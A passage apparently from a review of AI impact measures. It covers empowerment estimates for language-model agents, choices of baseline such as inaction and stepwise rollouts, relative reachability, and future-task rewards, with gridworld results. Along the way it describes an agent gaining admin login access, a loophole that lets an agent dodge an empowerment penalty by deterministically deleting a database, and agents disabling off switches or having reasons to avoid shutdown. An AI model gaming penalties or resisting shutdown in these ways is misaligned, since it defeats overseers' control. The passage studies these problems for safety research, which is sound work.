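The unreliable button scores lower on empowerment than the lamp switch because its result is harder to predict, even though it can black out a city. Penalising empowerment would therefore push the agent away from the panel of lamps and towards the button.

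Other recent work uses the concept to protect people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives an AI the objective of preserving human power. It replaces the information formula with a measure based on a model of how people pursue their goals.

### Estimating empowerment in language-model agents

The formula requires the probability of every next state after every action, which nobody can list for an agent that reads and writes text. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026, first posted September 2025) estimate a related quantity, "effective empowerment", which drops the maximum and uses the actions the agent actually tends to take. They train a network on records of the agent's behaviour to score how well a later observation fits with the current one, both with and without the agent's action as an input. The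 estimate is the average improvement in the score when the action is included. Because the network compares the meanings of texts, it can treat two descriptions of the same situation as nearly the same.

The estimates ranked states in roughly the right order in small puzzles where Song and colleagues could calculate the answer directly, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When they stopped an agent from reasoning step by step, its effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Agents with higher estimates earned more reward on three of four kinds of website.

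In the experiment most relevant to power-seeking, the agent had to find a username and password before it could use a website's administrator panel. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an error of the estimator.) The method identified the moment when the agent gained access, although nothing in it specified that passwords matter.

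It also gave high scores to agents that had gained nothing useful. One model kept leaving the test site for the real Reddit, and the variety of pages it saw there raised its score. In a customer-service test where every model failed almost all the tasks, the smaller models scored higher because they made up many different invalid commands and got back many different error messages.

Song and colleagues propose the estimate for evaluating and monitoring agents, which suits it better than use as a penalty. A monitor could use it to flag a moment like the login for a person to check, without needing a list of dangerous actions. As a penalty, it would discourage competence, because the estimate tends to rise with task performance. It would also have a loophole that the original formula lacks. If an agent always takes the same action in a given situation, an observer learns nothing from seeing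 it, so the agent's effective empowerment there is zero. An agent could therefore avoid the penalty for deleting the production database by deleting it every time it had the chance, rather than half the time.

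## What the agent's effects are compared with

Researchers have mostly measured an agent's effects against one of three baselines: the starting state, the state that would have followed if the agent had never acted, and the state that would have followed if it had skipped only its latest action.

### The starting state

The starting state is the easiest baseline to compute, since the agent only has to record it once and doesn't have to predict anything. Some methods for safe exploration already use this baseline by training a second policy that earns reward for returning the agent to where it began.

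Comparing the world with its starting state works well if the agent is the only thing that changes the world. If other things change it too, the agent has a reason to stop them. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock, whose moving hands take the room further from its starting state.

To test for this behaviour, Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Without a penalty, the agent leaves the sushi alone. With a penalty for departing from the starting state, it has a reason to take the dish away, because nobody can put the sushi back once the person has eaten it. This is interference,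 because the agent keeps the world close to the baseline by stopping a change that it did not cause.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea into a formal test. The test sets the task reward to zero everywhere, so that only the penalty remains, and uses a default policy such as standing still. If some other policy scores better than the default, the penalty gives the agent a reason to interfere. The starting-state penalty fails this test in the restaurant, because an agent with no task would score better by taking the sushi than by standing still.

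### Inaction from the start

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. To compute it at step t, the agent runs a model of the world from the initial state and chooses the no-op t times. The person eats the sushi in this simulation too, so the agent is not penalized for leaving the dish alone.

In a world without chance events, an agent that does nothing matches the inaction baseline exactly, so its penalty is zero at every step. Because no policy can have a lower penalty, the inaction baseline always passes the test for interference in such a world.

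Chance events make the comparison harder. Suppose a visitor to the robot's room knocks over a vase one time in ten. Krakovna and colleagues want the robot not to interfere when the visitor would knock it over, and to avoid breaking the vase itself the other nine times. The robot therefore has to compare the room with how this visitor would have left it today, not with an average over many visits. A programmer can simulate this by running the actual and counterfactual worlds with the same random numbers, but it is unclear how to do it outside a simulation.

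Lindner and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite for chaotic environments. Like Armstrong and Levinstein, they would compare probabilities, averaging over all disturbances the agent didn't cause. But a robot that kept the visitor away from the vase, and then smashed it one time in ten, would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged.

"Doing nothing" also has more than one meaning. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world where the AI is never switched on. This differs slightly from a world where the AI is running but idle, because people who can see that it is running may act differently even if it does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose sealing the AI in a box that hides whether it is on, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions. They also acknowledge that if the first attempt to switch it on failed, the designers would probably try again, and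 the "off" world would soon contain a running AI.

A more practical difficulty is that the agent's model has to run from the very start. Schimpf and Fluri point out in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that the simulation's errors accumulate for as long as the agent operates.

Even with a perfect model, the inaction baseline can create a bad incentive when the task is to change what would have happened. In another gridworld from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline world nobody takes the vase off, so it breaks, and from then on the rescued vase counts as a deviation. The agent can collect its reward and then remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing the results of one's own actions to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

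Changing λ doesn't prevent this. Let d be 1 on any step when the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9 and let the run continue forever. If nobody touches the vase, it breaks on step 4. The robot takes it off on step 1 and gets a single reward of 1. If it then keeps the vase safe, the penalty is λ on step 4 and on every later step, which totals 7.29λ after discounting. If it puts the vase back on step 2, the vase breaks on step 5, so the two worlds differ only on step 4 and the discounted penalty is 0.73λ. The reward is the same either way, so putting the vase back is better for every positive λ.

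### Inaction for the latest step

Turner and colleagues removed the reason for offsetting by restarting the comparison at every step. Their stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing for one step. Once the robot has taken the vase off the belt, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too. The robot receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change, and would receive another for putting the vase back. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so this baseline gives no reason for interference either.

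Each baseline also rests on an assumption about why the world suits people. According to Turner and colleagues, the starting-state baseline assumes that people had already arranged things well when the agent arrived. The baseline of inaction from the start assumes that the processes then under way would have arranged them well. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

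The last assumption seems the most realistic for a robot that works among people for a long time. Suppose the robot moved a cupboard last year, and the owner has since put a desk where the cupboard used to be. An agent that still compares the room with last year's plan has a reason to move the cupboard back. Naiff and Goel say of offsetting in general that reversing an old change may do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it.

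In its plain form, the stepwise baseline misses any harm that takes longer than one step to occur. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still falling and unbroken one step later. It is also unbroken in the baseline, where the robot is still holding it. When the vase reaches the ground, it would have broken whether or not the robot did anything on that last step, so the robot is never penalized for the breakage.

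### Inaction rollouts

The usual repair is to look ahead. An inaction rollout is a simulation of what would happen from a given state if the agent did nothing from then on. To score an action, the agent runs two of them. Suppose the vase is safe on the floor and the robot puts it on the belt, where it will break three steps later:

1. The first rollout starts from the actual state, with the vase on the belt. The robot does nothing more, and three steps later the vase breaks.
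2. The second rollout starts from the stepwise baseline, with the vase still on the floor. The robot does nothing here either, and the vase stays whole.
3. The agent compares the two futures one step at a time. They agree on whether the vase is whole until the third step, and differ from then on.
4. The agent pays for the difference immediately, on the step when it puts the vase on the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the two futures at every later step and give distant steps less weight. In the simplest version of their formula, the penalty before multiplying by λ is

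(1 − γ) · sum over k of γᵏ · d(first rollout after k steps, second rollout after k steps)

The factor 1 − γ keeps the total from exceeding 1 as long as d never exceeds 1. For the vase, the terms from k = 3 onwards add up to γ³, or 0.73. Turner and colleagues instead compare the futures at a single step, the ninth in their experiments. This is easier to calculate, but a vase that breaks on the tenth step adds nothing to the robot's penalty.

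We can now compare the baselines on the rescue task, with the same numbers as before:

| Baseline | Rescues the vase and keeps it safe | Rescues the vase and puts it back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 1 − 6.56λ |
| Inaction from the start | 1 − 7.29λ | 1 − 0.73λ |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 1 − 0.73λ | 1 − 1.39λ |

The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot by 0.73λ for rescuing the vase, because the vase would otherwise have broken. Putting it back would add a penalty nearly as large, so the robot keeps it safe. The starting-state baseline gives an even better result here, since the vase was whole when the run began, but it would also make the robot take people's sushi away.

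Rollouts also have a flaw, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with an agent considering a jump. The first rollout simulates the agent taking its action and then doing nothing. The simulated agent therefore doesn't prepare to land, so a harmless jump looks like a fall. They suggest simulating some other policy after the action, such as the one the agent is currently following.

Naiff and Goel consider an agent that chooses a whole plan for the next few steps and compares it with doing nothing for the same period. Within that period, this is the same as the inaction baseline. It brings back some offsetting, because the agent has a reason to undo its own changes before the period ends. The agent also ignores any effects that come later. Naiff and Goel think this may be a good compromise, because people often want an agent to clean up after itself in the short run.

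### The front door

Krakovna and colleagues argue against the stepwise baseline, which several of them had favoured in their earlier paper, using the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the shop. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase. People want the agent to close the door behind it, although this is offsetting too.

While the agent is still inside, it compares opening the door with standing still. In the first rollout the door stays open and the vase breaks, while in the second the door stays shut. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, before the vase breaks.

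Once the agent is outside, the open door is part of the baseline. If the agent walks to the shop, the vase breaks, but it would also have broken if the agent had stood still on the doorstep, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door takes an extra step and doesn't cancel the penalty the agent already received for opening it. If the deviation measure counts improvements as well as losses, closing the door adds to the penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

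If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent is compared with a house where the door is closed and the vase is intact, and it can return to that state by closing the door. The stepwise baseline could also make the agent too cautious: if λ is large, the penalty for the vase could keep it at home, even though it could go out and close the door without harming anything.

Delayed effects can be much worse than a broken vase. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes a car on a straight road, with a pedestrian crossing at a red light ahead. The car has to accelerate to get anywhere, and once it is moving, doing nothing means driving through the light and hitting the pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent has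 no reason to brake.

So an agent should sometimes undo its own effects and sometimes leave them alone. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the purpose of the task. The agent took the vase off the belt in order to save it, so it shouldn't undo that. It opened the door only to get to the shop, so it should close the door afterwards. The stepwise baseline can't make this distinction, because it removes the incentive to undo any effect.

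Krakovna and colleagues propose returning to inaction from the start as the baseline, which allows offsetting, and relying on the task reward to protect the results that people want. They think it reasonable to expect the task reward to cover what the agent is supposed to achieve. In the vase example, the designer rewards the agent on every step that the vase is off the belt, instead of once for taking it off. Keeping the vase safe is then worth 10 − 7.29λ and putting it back is worth 1 − 0.73λ, so the agent keeps the vase safe as long as λ is below about 1.37.

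Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- The state in which the task is complete may also contain side effects. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may be large enough to make it accept those side effects too.
- Many tasks have no moment of completion. An agent that runs a factory, for example, earns reward bit by bit for as long as it works.
- An agent that goes on earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

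The third objection is the most serious for anyone who wants an impact measure to curb power-seeking. If the robot is rewarded only once, it has no more reward to gain after rescuing the vase, so it loses nothing by being shut down. If it is rewarded on every step, it loses up to 9 units of future reward by being shut down after the first step, provided that shutdown ends the run. A designer could make the reward also count the steps after shutdown, but the robot might still have an incentive to stay on to guard the vase.

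Lindner and colleagues also doubt that a task reward can cover all the results people want, except in simple tasks. Suppose the owner comes home, finds the vase whole and fills it with flowers for a party. None of this happens in the baseline world, and a reward for keeping the vase off the belt doesn't cover flowers or parties. The penalty would still give the robot a reason to spoil the party if it could do so without breaking the vase.

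Vika offers another option for tasks that give reward only when part of the task is completed. The agent uses the inaction baseline, but restarts it from the current state whenever it receives task reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the baseline has the vase off the belt, so putting it back counts as a change. The agent on its way to the shop hasn't received any reward yet, so its baseline still has the door shut. This handles both examples, but it depends on when the reward arrives. If a designer added a small reward for leaving the house to speed up learning, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the agent would again have no reason to close it. The agent also still needs rollouts whenever the baseline restarts and at the end of the run, or it could set up a delayed effect without being penalized for it.

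### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines work best for an agent that can safely stop, such as a cleaning robot. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. If the agent took over while the car was parked, the baseline of inaction from the start is harmless, because the car never leaves. If it took over from a human driver at full speed, the car crashes in that baseline. Every further minute of safe driving then counts as a deviation, and the agent could return to the baseline by crashing.

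The stepwise baseline has this problem whenever the car is moving, however the journey began. With rollouts, the agent compares a future in which it steers for one step before letting go of the wheel with one in which it lets go immediately. Both futures may end in a crash, so the penalty does little to separate good driving from bad. For example, scraping the barrier might add almost no penalty if the car would hit the barrier anyway. Naiff and Goel expect this problem in any task that requires a series of actions and becomes harmful if the agent suddenly stops.

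Krakovna and colleagues reply that a baseline should represent what happens by default, which may not be safe. Doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but in their view the agent doesn't cause them, so they aren't its side effects. This is a good answer for the sushi, which the person would have eaten if the agent had never existed. It is much less convincing for the car, which nobody else is steering because everyone has left that job to the agent. Most people would say that a driver who lets go of the wheel has caused the crash.

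A bad default can also cancel the penalty altogether. Schimpf and Fluri argue this about the method in the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, which rewards an agent for remaining able to do future tasks, but only tasks that it could also have done by default. In their example, a second, hostile AI will destroy the Earth unless the first one prevents it. In the simulated world where the first AI does nothing, hardly any future task is possible, so the extra reward falls to zero whatever the first AI actually does, and only its task reward influences its choices. They ran no experiment, but the reasoning also applies to smaller disasters. If a robot puts out a fire that would have burned down a house, the house is destroyed in its baseline, so a penalty that counts only losses would let the robot break everything in the house without being penalized.

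### A safe policy or a causal account

One alternative is to replace the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe. For the car, this might mean slowing down and pulling over. The agent would compare the effects of its driving with those of a car stopped at the roadside, and a crash would count as a large deviation. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing such a policy takes a lot of time and isn't always possible. In 2021 they considered it an open problem for tasks that need continuous control, and thought researchers would have to solve it before using impact penalties there.

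Using a safe policy as the baseline also gives up some of the generality that made impact measures attractive. A reader of Victoria Krakovna's post asked why a baseline shouldn't include a judgement about whether the default is good. Krakovna answered that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. That input may be worthwhile for the car, since somebody already has to decide what it should do in an emergency. It is harder to see who would write a safe policy for a general-purpose assistant.

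In the same discussion, Turner proposed a less demanding version that trains a weaker policy and uses its next action as the baseline at each step. This baseline would reflect what normally happens, such as a driver holding the wheel. But the penalty would not count any harm that the weaker policy does by default.

The same reader suggested comparing each possible outcome with the present state. A collision would then count as a big change and braking as a small one. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now, so being switched off would be one of the largest changes it could undergo.

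Lindner and colleagues instead propose to address offsetting directly, by working out which changes are consequences of the task. They start from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. If the task is to reach a particular goal state, its consequences are everything the arrows from that state lead to. The baseline should stop the agent from interfering with those consequences and let it undo everything else. In the belt example, the goal is to have the vase off the belt, and an arrow leads from that state to the vase staying whole, so the agent must leave it whole. In the house example, the goal is to be at the shop, and the vase breaks because the door is open, not because the agent is at the shop, so the agent may prevent the break.

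This gives the right answer in both examples and doesn't require the designer to reward every good result. But someone has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to tasks without a goal state. The graph also doesn't separate good consequences from bad ones. If the box-carrying robot delivers its box in front of a fire exit, the blocked exit is a consequence of completing the task, so the rule would forbid the robot to clear it.

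## Penalising lost options

Once the designer has chosen a baseline, the agent also needs a measure of how far the world has moved from it. Krakovna and colleagues measure this by the options the agent has lost. Breaking the vase counts as a large change because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Moving the vase slightly counts as a small change or none, because the robot can move it back.

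### Reachability

The reachability of state y from state x is a number between 0 and 1, and it is higher the sooner the agent can get from x to y:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N]

N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, E averages over chance events, and γ_r is a discount factor used only for reachability. If γ_r is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ_r is 1, the number of steps makes no difference, and R is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

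The simplest penalty built on this is unreachability, the difficulty of getting from the actual state s to the baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

When γ_r is 1 and there are no chance events, this penalises only irreversible changes. A lower γ_r also penalises changes that take time to undo. If the robot has moved a wheelchair and would need ten steps to put everything back, the penalty at γ_r = 0.99 is about 0.10.

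Unreachability can't exceed 1, and a single irreversible change reaches that maximum. After breaking one vase, the robot can break a hundred more without increasing its penalty. This matters most when the task itself requires an irreversible change. A cooking robot gets the maximum penalty for breaking the first egg, and as Krakovna and colleagues remark in their 2020 paper, setting the kitchen on fire would not increase it.

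### Counting all the states

Relative reachability solves this problem by looking at every state, not only the baseline state. For each state x, the agent calculates how much harder x is to reach from the actual state than it would have been from the baseline. The penalty is the average of these losses:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · sum over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. The max sets the term to zero whenever x has become easier to reach, so a gain in one state's reachability can't offset a loss in another's.

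Suppose a robot can stand in any of four positions in a room with two vases, each whole or broken. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The robot can walk freely between the positions, it can break a vase but not mend one, and γ_r is 1. At the start it can reach all 16 states, including those with broken vases, because it could break them. Once it has broken the first vase, it can reach only the eight states in which that vase is broken. If it breaks the second as well, four states remain, one for each position. Compared with the starting state, the penalties are:

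| What the robot has broken | States within reach | Relative reachability | Unreachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| One vase | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both vases | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |

Relative reachability therefore gives the robot a reason to spare the second vase, though a weaker one than it had for the first. In a room with more vases, each breakage halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, before scaling by λ. The first vase adds 0.5 and the tenth adds about 0.001. Breaking a hundred vases is penalised less than twice as much as breaking one, whatever the value of λ. To protect the tenth vase as strongly as the first, a designer would have to multiply λ by 512, and the robot might then refuse to do anything useful.

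With γ_r below 1, the robot is penalised even for walking. For example, if an empty room has four positions in a row and γ_r is 0.99, stepping from the first position to the second lowers the first position's reachability from 1 to 0.99. The other three become easier to reach, but the formula ignores gains, so the penalty is 0.01/4, or 0.0025.

Relative reachability also differs from a penalty on lost empowerment because it ignores gains. Empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reliably reach, not on which ones. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that destroys the sushi on a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The agent loses some options and gains others, so its empowerment might not change. Relative reachability would still count every lost state that involved the sushi.

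The penalty still misses some losses. Discounting accounts for the time it takes to reach a state, but not for other costs, such as money. If the robot could replace a broken vase in one step by spending its owner's savings, states with an intact vase would still count as close by. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for such costs. Krakovna, a co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, also acknowledged in a 2018 post for the institute that people may care about some effects that don't reduce future options. For example, a robot could read its owner's diary and still be able to reach every state of the room.

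### The Box environment

Krakovna and colleagues reused the gridworld in which the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, and called it Box. The longer, safer route pushes the box to the right.

An agent that pushes the box to the right can later push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box and can never return to its exact starting state. Both routes are therefore irreversible, and unreachability is 1 for both. Since the agent also loses a point for every step, it takes the shorter route, which leaves the box in the corner.

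Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for the box in the corner than for the box on the right. With the box in the corner, every state in which it is anywhere else is unreachable, whereas most of those states remain reachable with the box on the right. Krakovna granted on AXRP that the inability to return could look like an artefact of a toy environment, but thought it illustrated a real point, that changes can be irreversible to different degrees. A box against a wall can still slide along it, while a box in a corner can't move at all.

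### Every baseline with every measure

Krakovna and colleagues tested this reasoning by training agents with every pairing of three baselines and three deviation measures, one of which was the change in attainable utility for arbitrary auxiliary rewards. They also varied the discounting and compared versions of the measures that counted only losses with versions that also counted gains.

The agent was a tabular Q-learner, which stores a separate estimate of Q for each state and action. It learned for 10,000 episodes, gradually exploring less, and made no random moves in the last 1,000. It estimated reachability from the moves it had seen, but the experimenters gave it a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. A score hidden from the agent was 1 for the best behaviour and 0 for the bad behaviour that each gridworld was designed to reveal. Each result averages 20 runs.

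The Sushi gridworld tests whether the agent interferes, the Vase gridworld tests whether it puts a rescued vase back on the belt, and the Box gridworld tests sensitivity to the size of the damage.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Fails Box | Fails Box; also fails Vase if discounted | Fails Box |
| Relative reachability | Fails Sushi | Fails Vase, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | Passes all three |
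| Attainable utility | Fails Sushi | Fails Vase, though only some of the time if counting only losses | Passes all three |

The failures in Box vary by row of the table, and the failures in Sushi and Vase vary mostly by column. This supports the claim that insensitivity to magnitude comes from the deviation measure, while interference and offsetting come from the baseline.

The exception in the Vase column shows how the two choices interact. In the baseline world, nobody rescues the vase and it breaks. In the actual world, the vase is whole, but the agent can still reach every state with a broken vase because it can break the vase itself. If γ_r is 1 and only losses count, the rescue incurs no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset. If γ_r is below 1, the states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than in the baseline, and the agent can remove the resulting small penalty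 by putting the vase back. If gains count, being able to reach states with a whole vase is itself a deviation. A designer who compares the world with inaction from the start can therefore avoid offsetting by penalising only irreversible losses, but then the robot can move wheelchairs around without penalty.

Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes Sushi because the agent can't return to the start of that gridworld whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and never affects its choices. Krakovna described this on AXRP as another artefact, since we would generally expect a penalty on irreversible change to encourage interference. In the first version of the Vase gridworld, the agent collected its reward repeatedly by taking the vase off the belt and putting it back on. Krakovna changed the layout so that the agent couldn't catch up with a vase it had put back. She later became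 less enthusiastic about the test because it depends on a badly designed task reward.

The fourth gridworld was Survival, where agents penalised only for losses disabled the off switch if the baseline was inaction from the start. The version of relative reachability that passed the first three tests with this baseline therefore fails the fourth, and the versions that leave the switch alone fail Vase. All the penalties that used the starting state as the baseline left the switch alone, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to disabling it being irreversible. They have no result for the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts assumes a world without chance events, and Survival has them. None of the combinations they tested on all four gridworlds passed every test.

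The scores also show each penalty at its best, because the experimenters tried eight values of its weight λ, from 0.1 to 300, in each gridworld and kept the one with the highest hidden score. This is a fair way to test whether any weight produces the right behaviour. But the designer of a real robot has no hidden score to consult, and the experiments don't show how often they would pick a good weight.

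### Future tasks

Relative reachability began as a formula that seemed to fit people's intuitions about impact. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive such a formula from the reason people care about side effects. They argue that we care because we may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. On this view, a broken vase wouldn't matter in a room that nobody would ever use again.

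They therefore reward the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks. Each future task i consists of reaching one particular goal state, and F(i) is the probability that this task comes next. They give every state the same probability. If N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal from state s, the extra reward in a world without chance events is

λ · D(s) · sum over i of F(i) · γ^N_i(s)

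The designer adds this to the task reward, so here λ weights a reward instead of a penalty. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends in state s and 1 − γ on earlier steps, as if the task had a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. Rewarding the agent for being able to return to its starting state is the special case where the only possible future task is to return there.

In this form the reward encourages interference, because the agent loses future tasks even when someone else puts them out of reach. Suppose the state "sushi on the belt" turns into "sushi eaten" unless the agent intervenes. The agent can reach either state from the first, but only "sushi eaten" from the second. It then gets more reward by keeping the sushi from being eaten, unless the task that needs it eaten is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the task that needs it on the belt. At γ = 0.9, it would have to be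 at least ten times as likely.

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the beginning. For each future task, both agents set out for the goal, one from the actual state s and the other from the baseline state s′. Whichever arrives first has to wait, and the real agent earns credit only when both are there. The extra reward becomes

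λ · D(s) · sum over i of F(i) · E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))]

With γ at 0.9, the credit for a single task works out as follows:

| Steps the agent needs | Steps the reference agent needs | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.43 |
| Can't reach the goal | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Can't reach the goal | 0 |

The agent gains no credit for being better placed than the reference agent, but loses credit for being worse placed. As the last row shows, if the person would have eaten the sushi by default, a future task that needs it earns no credit, even if the agent protects the sushi.

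In a world without chance events, this reward provably gives no incentive to interfere. Let n be the number of steps the agent needs for some future task and n′ the number the reference agent needs. The larger of the two is at least n′, so the credit is at most γ^n′. An agent that does nothing is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets exactly γ^n′ for every task at every step. Without a task reward, no policy can do better.

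In such a world the method also gives the same incentives as relative reachability with inaction from the start as the baseline. The credit for a task is the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′. The loss that relative reachability penalises is γ^n′ minus this credit, and the agent has no control over γ^n′. Krakovna told AXRP that it was reassuring to arrive at nearly the same measure from a different starting point. However, the derivation makes the strong assumption that every state is an equally likely goal, while most arrangements of a room are ones nobody would ever ask for.

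The proof fails when chance is involved, as with the visitor who breaks the vase one time in ten. Suppose the agent simulates the reference world with independent random events. If the agent does nothing, the vase is whole in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If it keeps the visitor out, the vase certainly survives in the actual world and the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent earns more credit by interfering. If the same chance events happen in both worlds, the probability is 0.9 either way and the incentive disappears.

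Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna on AXRP, noticed another gap in the definition of interference. It covers only which policy is best when there is no task. When there is a task, the agent has to leave the default policy, and the definition doesn't determine how to rank the others. For example, two routes to the same goal might differ only in whether the agent takes the sushi. Krakovna agreed that this mattered but had no answer.

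### What the future-tasks agents did

Krakovna and colleagues compared this method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. They used Sushi, Box, a simpler Vase gridworld in which the vase stands on the shortest path, and a new gridworld called Soko-coin. In Soko-coin, the agent has to collect coins, but boxes are in the way. It can reach the coins sooner by pushing the boxes against walls, but then it can't move them back. Each coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the task requires irreversible actions.

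The numbers below are the average interference or side effects per episode. "Exact" agents calculated the future-task reward directly for a sample of ten goals, while "network" agents used a small neural network to estimate it.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
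| Future tasks without reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks without reference agent, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with reference agent, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In the vase environment, an agent could reach the goal without doing anything irreversible, and the agent rewarded for being able to return to the start left the vase intact. In Soko-coin, it lost that reward by collecting coins, and then treated the boxes as carelessly as an agent with no extra reward. This is an example of the omelette problem. The exact future-tasks agent collected the coins and went around the boxes.

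The reference agent made a difference only in Sushi, the one gridworld of the five where something changes without the agent's involvement. The result is clear, but it rests on one small example of a process that the agent should leave alone.

### Paying for the final state

Both methods compute reachability at every step. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, proposed a penalty that needs only a distance between states. They call it a distance-impact penalty. As Naiff and Goel write it, the agent's penalty for one step is

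γ · d(next state, its baseline) − d(current state, its baseline)

The agent loses reward when it moves away from the baseline and regains it when it returns. Over a whole run, the distance after every step except the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the agent starts at the baseline and the run lasts T steps, the discounted total penalty is γᵀ times the final distance.

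Suppose the box-carrying robot breaks a vase on the second of its four steps, with γ at 0.9 and a distance of 1 for a broken vase. The distance-impact penalty is 0.9⁴λ, or about 0.66λ, compared with 2.44λ if the robot is penalised on every step. The penalty depends only on whether the vase is broken at the end, regardless of when it broke. The detour is better for the robot once λ exceeds about 0.21.

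This suits an agent that has to make a mess before it can tidy up. A robot that opens the front door and closes it again before the run ends incurs no net penalty, as long as no vase has fallen. Griffin and colleagues also point out that the penalty works immediately with model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without predicting the effects of each action. In their gridworlds, it prevented side effects and still let the agents complete their tasks.

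The same cancellation removes the penalty for any harm that is over by the end. A robot could take away someone's wheelchair for an hour and bring it back without being penalised. The penalty also fails to prevent offsetting if the robot puts the rescued vase back on the belt early enough for it to break before the run ends. Longer runs weaken the penalty, because γᵀ shrinks as T grows. With γ at 0.9, the penalty for a broken vase is 0.66λ after four steps but only 0.35λ after ten. If the run never ends and the distance can't grow without limit, the total penalty is zero whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. This kind of penalty is therefore useful for a task that ends, such as a delivery, but not for an agent that runs a factory indefinitely.

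### The cost of counting states

Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. The room with two vases has 16 states and 256 pairs, but with 20 vases it would have about 4.2 million states and nearly 18 trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure isn't practical beyond gridworlds. The exact future-tasks method avoids some of this work by sampling, but it ran out of memory when Soko-coin grew from two boxes to three.

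The 2020 experiments used a neural network to try to avoid the growth. The network takes two states and estimates how soon the agent could get from one to the other, so the estimates for each pair don't have to be stored separately. Krakovna and colleagues trained it on goals drawn from a set of 100 states that the agent had encountered. It took about 0.2 seconds per episode in Soko-coin but was less reliable than the exact method. With three boxes, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three without the extra reward.

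They also found a way to do without an exact model of inaction. The agent recorded what happened when it took the no-op, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never done so. This worked about as well as the exact model in these gridworlds. It would work less well in an environment that changes on its own and where the agent rarely takes the no-op.

Another difficulty is that an agent in a large world may never be able to return to exactly the same state. If a state includes the position of every air molecule, nearly every state is out of reach whatever the agent does. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues has a variant for large state spaces that gives partial credit for getting close. An agent that comes within distance δ of a state gets credit of e^−δ, which is 1 for an exact match and about 0.37 at a distance of 1. But this variant requires a measure of distance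 between states, which reachability was supposed to replace.

### Why gaining power costs nothing

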